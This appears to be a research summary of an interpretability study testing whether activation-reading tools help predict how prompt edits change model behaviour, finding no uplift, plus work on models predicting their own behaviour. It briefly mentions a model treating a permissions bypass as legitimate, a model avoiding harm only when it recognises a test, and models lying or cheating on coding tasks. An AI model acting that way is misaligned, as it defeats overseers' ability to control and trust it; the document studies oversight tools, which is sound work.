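The main predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim, could use one tool up to five times, and then estimated the probability that the claim was true. The comparison predictor was the same model without a tool. Predictors could read activations but not change them.

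### No uplift from any tool

The table shows the AUROC for each predictor on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool raised any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's much worse. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, whether or not it reasoned before answering. Karvonen and colleagues then varied the number of tool calls and token positions, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings. In the tests of calls and positions, the change in AUROC was between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero.

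The test could still have missed a very small benefit. When Karvonen and colleagues compared two other predictors on about 1,500 claims, the confidence interval extended about 0.02 on either side of the estimate. A test of this size would probably detect a benefit of 0.03 but could easily miss one of 0.01.

The accuracy results are similar. Without a tool, Opus correctly judged 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones. With the natural-language autoencoder, it correctly judged 63% of the true claims and 81% of the false ones, so its overall accuracy fell from about 73.5% to 71.5%. The tool made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would do nothing, a shift that changes accuracy but has little effect on AUROC.

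### What the tool outputs leave out

Two examples show how this shift can help or hurt. In the first, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. None of the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't, so Opus correctly concluded that the edit would have no effect, and lowered its probability of an effect from 0.50 to 0.25.

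In the second, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and that changing the default would do nothing. Opus lowered its probability of an effect from 0.56 to 0.32, but the edit eliminated the behaviour.

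In both cases, Opus treated the absence of a cause from the descriptions as evidence against it, which is unsafe because the descriptions almost never state causes. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model examine the descriptions for 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour. The descriptions nearly always covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly linked the two in only 3 cases (0.6%). Reading every token of the transcript, not just the positions Opus had chosen, raised the figure to only 1.2%.

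Weaker clues were more common. At least one description supported the proposed link for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. But most of this information was already visible in the transcript, and adding the clues to the transcript-only prediction improved its AUROC by only 0.001.

The way researchers train natural-language autoencoders may explain the missing links. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a description can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation without correctly explaining what the activation does. If "Parameters named max and min" is enough to reconstruct the vector, training does not reward adding "which will cause a mistake about the range".

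The tools also read only the run on the original prompt, whereas the claim is about the run on the edited prompt. They can be useful when the question is about the prompt they read. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), an activation oracle correctly answered 71% of 489 multiple-choice questions about how Qwen3.6-27B would respond to a prompt, compared with 48% for GLM-5.3, a larger model that read the prompt as text. The oracle's training had included a similar task, predicting behaviour. In Karvonen and colleagues' test, the predictor already had the response to the original prompt and had to predict the effect of an edit.

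### How far the result reaches

Nobody knows how well an ideal read-only predictor could do, since some edits may have effects that can't be predicted without running the model. But it is possible to do at least slightly better than the transcript-only score, even if the tools didn't. On the unfiltered claims, two models that Karvonen and colleagues trained to predict their own behaviour beat Opus reading the same transcripts by 0.015 and 0.033 AUROC.

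The filtering of claims doesn't explain why the tools gave no uplift, because they gave none on the full set either. Filtering and balancing reduced 4,433 claims about Gemma to 1,294, mostly by removing those with vague causes.

The claims are still selected in a more basic way, because each concerns a cause that a language model thought of and could test by editing the prompt. Marks, one of the four researchers, makes this point in the discussion of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post announcing the results. He calls the test fair and says it made him less confident in the tools, but he expects interpretability to help most where experiments on the prompt are difficult. For example, a model might refrain from harming someone only because it recognises that it is being tested, and it is hard to write a convincing scenario in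 which the harm would be real.

Some causes in the test were hard to guess from the transcript, so the tools had a chance to help. When Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. Its reasoning mentioned the programme's popularity, but moving the title from the beginning of the list to the end reduced the count to 4 of 30. One untested explanation, from a commenter on the forum post, is that lists in the training data may usually start with the best programme. The choice could then reflect a simple correlation, which would leave little processing for a tool to detect.

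The result also doesn't cover methods that use weights or circuits. Gurnee and colleagues needed a detailed analysis of one behaviour to predict that "@@" would disrupt line breaks, and doing the same for hundreds of unrelated behaviours would take far more work than reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues say that activations alone may not contain the causal links, or that current tools may miss links that are there.

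Another defence of the tools is that they are better at suggesting causes than at checking them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. One cause, that Claude chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it, was the newer model's first guess in 7 of 10 attempts and the older model's in 2. The newer model may have known about this cause from training, because Lindsey and colleagues had reported it in 2025.

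These questions matter because Anthropic uses similar tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. A statement that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a counterfactual claim. In a blog post about the results, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims from the tools as no more than "suggestive evidence" and separating what the tool revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript.

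No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison of tools yet. The claims and code are public, and running the investigating model to generate a new set of claims costs about $3,300.

### Why the tools do better in auditing games

Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools for their success in auditing games. In these games, researchers fine-tune a model (train it further on narrow data) to have a secret or an odd habit, then measure whether a tool helps an investigator discover it. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to play Taboo, in which it must get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. An activation oracle revealed both the game and the word.

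An investigator can do well in this game by reading the concepts active at the start of the model's turn and looking for any that appear nowhere in the prompt. "Tree" stands out because nothing in the conversation explains it. In the randomNum case, by contrast, the cause is a pair of names in the prompt, so finding "max" and "min" in the activations only confirms that the model read them. Success in auditing games can also depend heavily on how researchers implanted the behaviour.

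Tools can sometimes reveal things that the text doesn't state, even when nobody has implanted them. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B either a text or autoencoder descriptions of four to eight activations from that text, and asked about hidden attributes such as the writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text. This doesn't contradict the result on prompt edits, because a stronger reader such as Opus might have recognised the native language from the text itself, and knowing that an attribute is present doesn't show what would happen if it changed.

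### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE to train models to answer yes or no when shown their own transcript and one claim about it. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims produced by Opus. They trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000 claims produced by its own investigations, so the larger model's improvement can't come from imitating a stronger model.

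They then tested both models on planted hints, which had not been part of the training. Each hint was either the user's opinion about a moral question or a cue towards one answer in a multiple-choice exam, and the models had to predict whether removing it would change their answer. The percentages below are calculated from the published error rates. Each row covers 300 questions, and the correct answer to half of them was "yes".

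| Model and hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 59% | 72% | 80% |

The skill transferred to every setting, but unevenly. Before training, the smaller model nearly always predicted a change and the larger one nearly always predicted none. After training, the larger model was still biased toward predicting no change, so its accuracy understates how much it learned.

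On new CHIVE claims, including some from simulated conversations unlike the training prompts, both trained models scored within 0.03 AUROC of Opus. By this measure, training brought an 8-billion-parameter model to about the level of a far stronger outside observer. Neither trained model clearly beat Opus on the filtered claims.

### Do models have privileged knowledge of themselves?

A model that predicts itself well may have privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that other models lack. Or it may have learned from the training examples how it usually behaves, which another model could also learn. To test which was true, Karvonen and colleagues trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then did the same with claims about Llama. If privileged access helped, each model should have predicted itself better than the other model did, but neither had an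 advantage.

Earlier results conflict. Binder and colleagues reported in 2024 that models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can, but they found no such advantage for planted hints. Belinda Li and colleagues did find one for hints, using the same Qwen and Llama models as Karvonen and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model may have to learn its general habits before it can use any private information. Learning those habits would take more examples for thousands of different behaviours than for one kind of hint.

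The strongest recent evidence for privileged access comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, which trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role. The observer reached an average AUROC of 0.907 on five tests, such as detecting lies and cheating on coding tasks. Its lead over other methods was largest on two tests that involve input edits. In one, it predicts whether the model's moral verdict would change if the user hadn't given an opinion. In the other, it predicts whether an irrelevant bet would shift the model's numerical estimate. Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen averaged only 0.684 and 0.647.

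That gap is too large to dismiss, but privileged access may not explain all of it. GLM-5.3, which had no training on data about Qwen, scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts, so the two larger models did poorly even for outsiders, perhaps because they learned badly from this kind of training. Karvonen and colleagues' design controls better for differences in learning ability, because each of their two models served as both insider and outsider, and a better learner would have won in both roles. The tasks also differ, and a model may have useful private information about whether it believed what it just wrote but none about how it would respond to a prompt it hasn't seen.

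### Explanations of unexpected behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues also asked the two Qwen models to explain their behaviour, and gave the explanations to five other models judging the claims. Explanations from the Qwen models without special training did not help. Explanations from models trained on CHIVE's written findings helped the weaker of the five models but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the trained models confidently proposed specific edits that often did not matter.

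This seems to conflict with *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where explanations from all 18 models improved predictions. The results probably differ because the studies tested different behaviours. The earlier study used records with a few named fields, so an explanation that identifies glucose as the deciding factor gives the reader a rule for the next patient. CHIVE selects for unexpected behaviour, much of which is mistaken. A model that misreads randomNum without detecting the error is unlikely to give the parameter names as the reason. Most of the benefit in the earlier study also remained when another model wrote the explanation, so a strong predictor with a full transcript may be able to infer much of the same information without an explanation.

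Opus's answers also depended on the form of the question. When Karvonen and colleagues asked Opus why a Qwen model gave its moral verdict, Opus attributed the verdict to the user's stated opinion every time, whether or not that opinion had made a difference. When they asked whether removing the opinion would change Qwen3-8B's verdict, Opus predicted a change in 67% of the cases where the verdict changed and 12% of the cases where it didn't.
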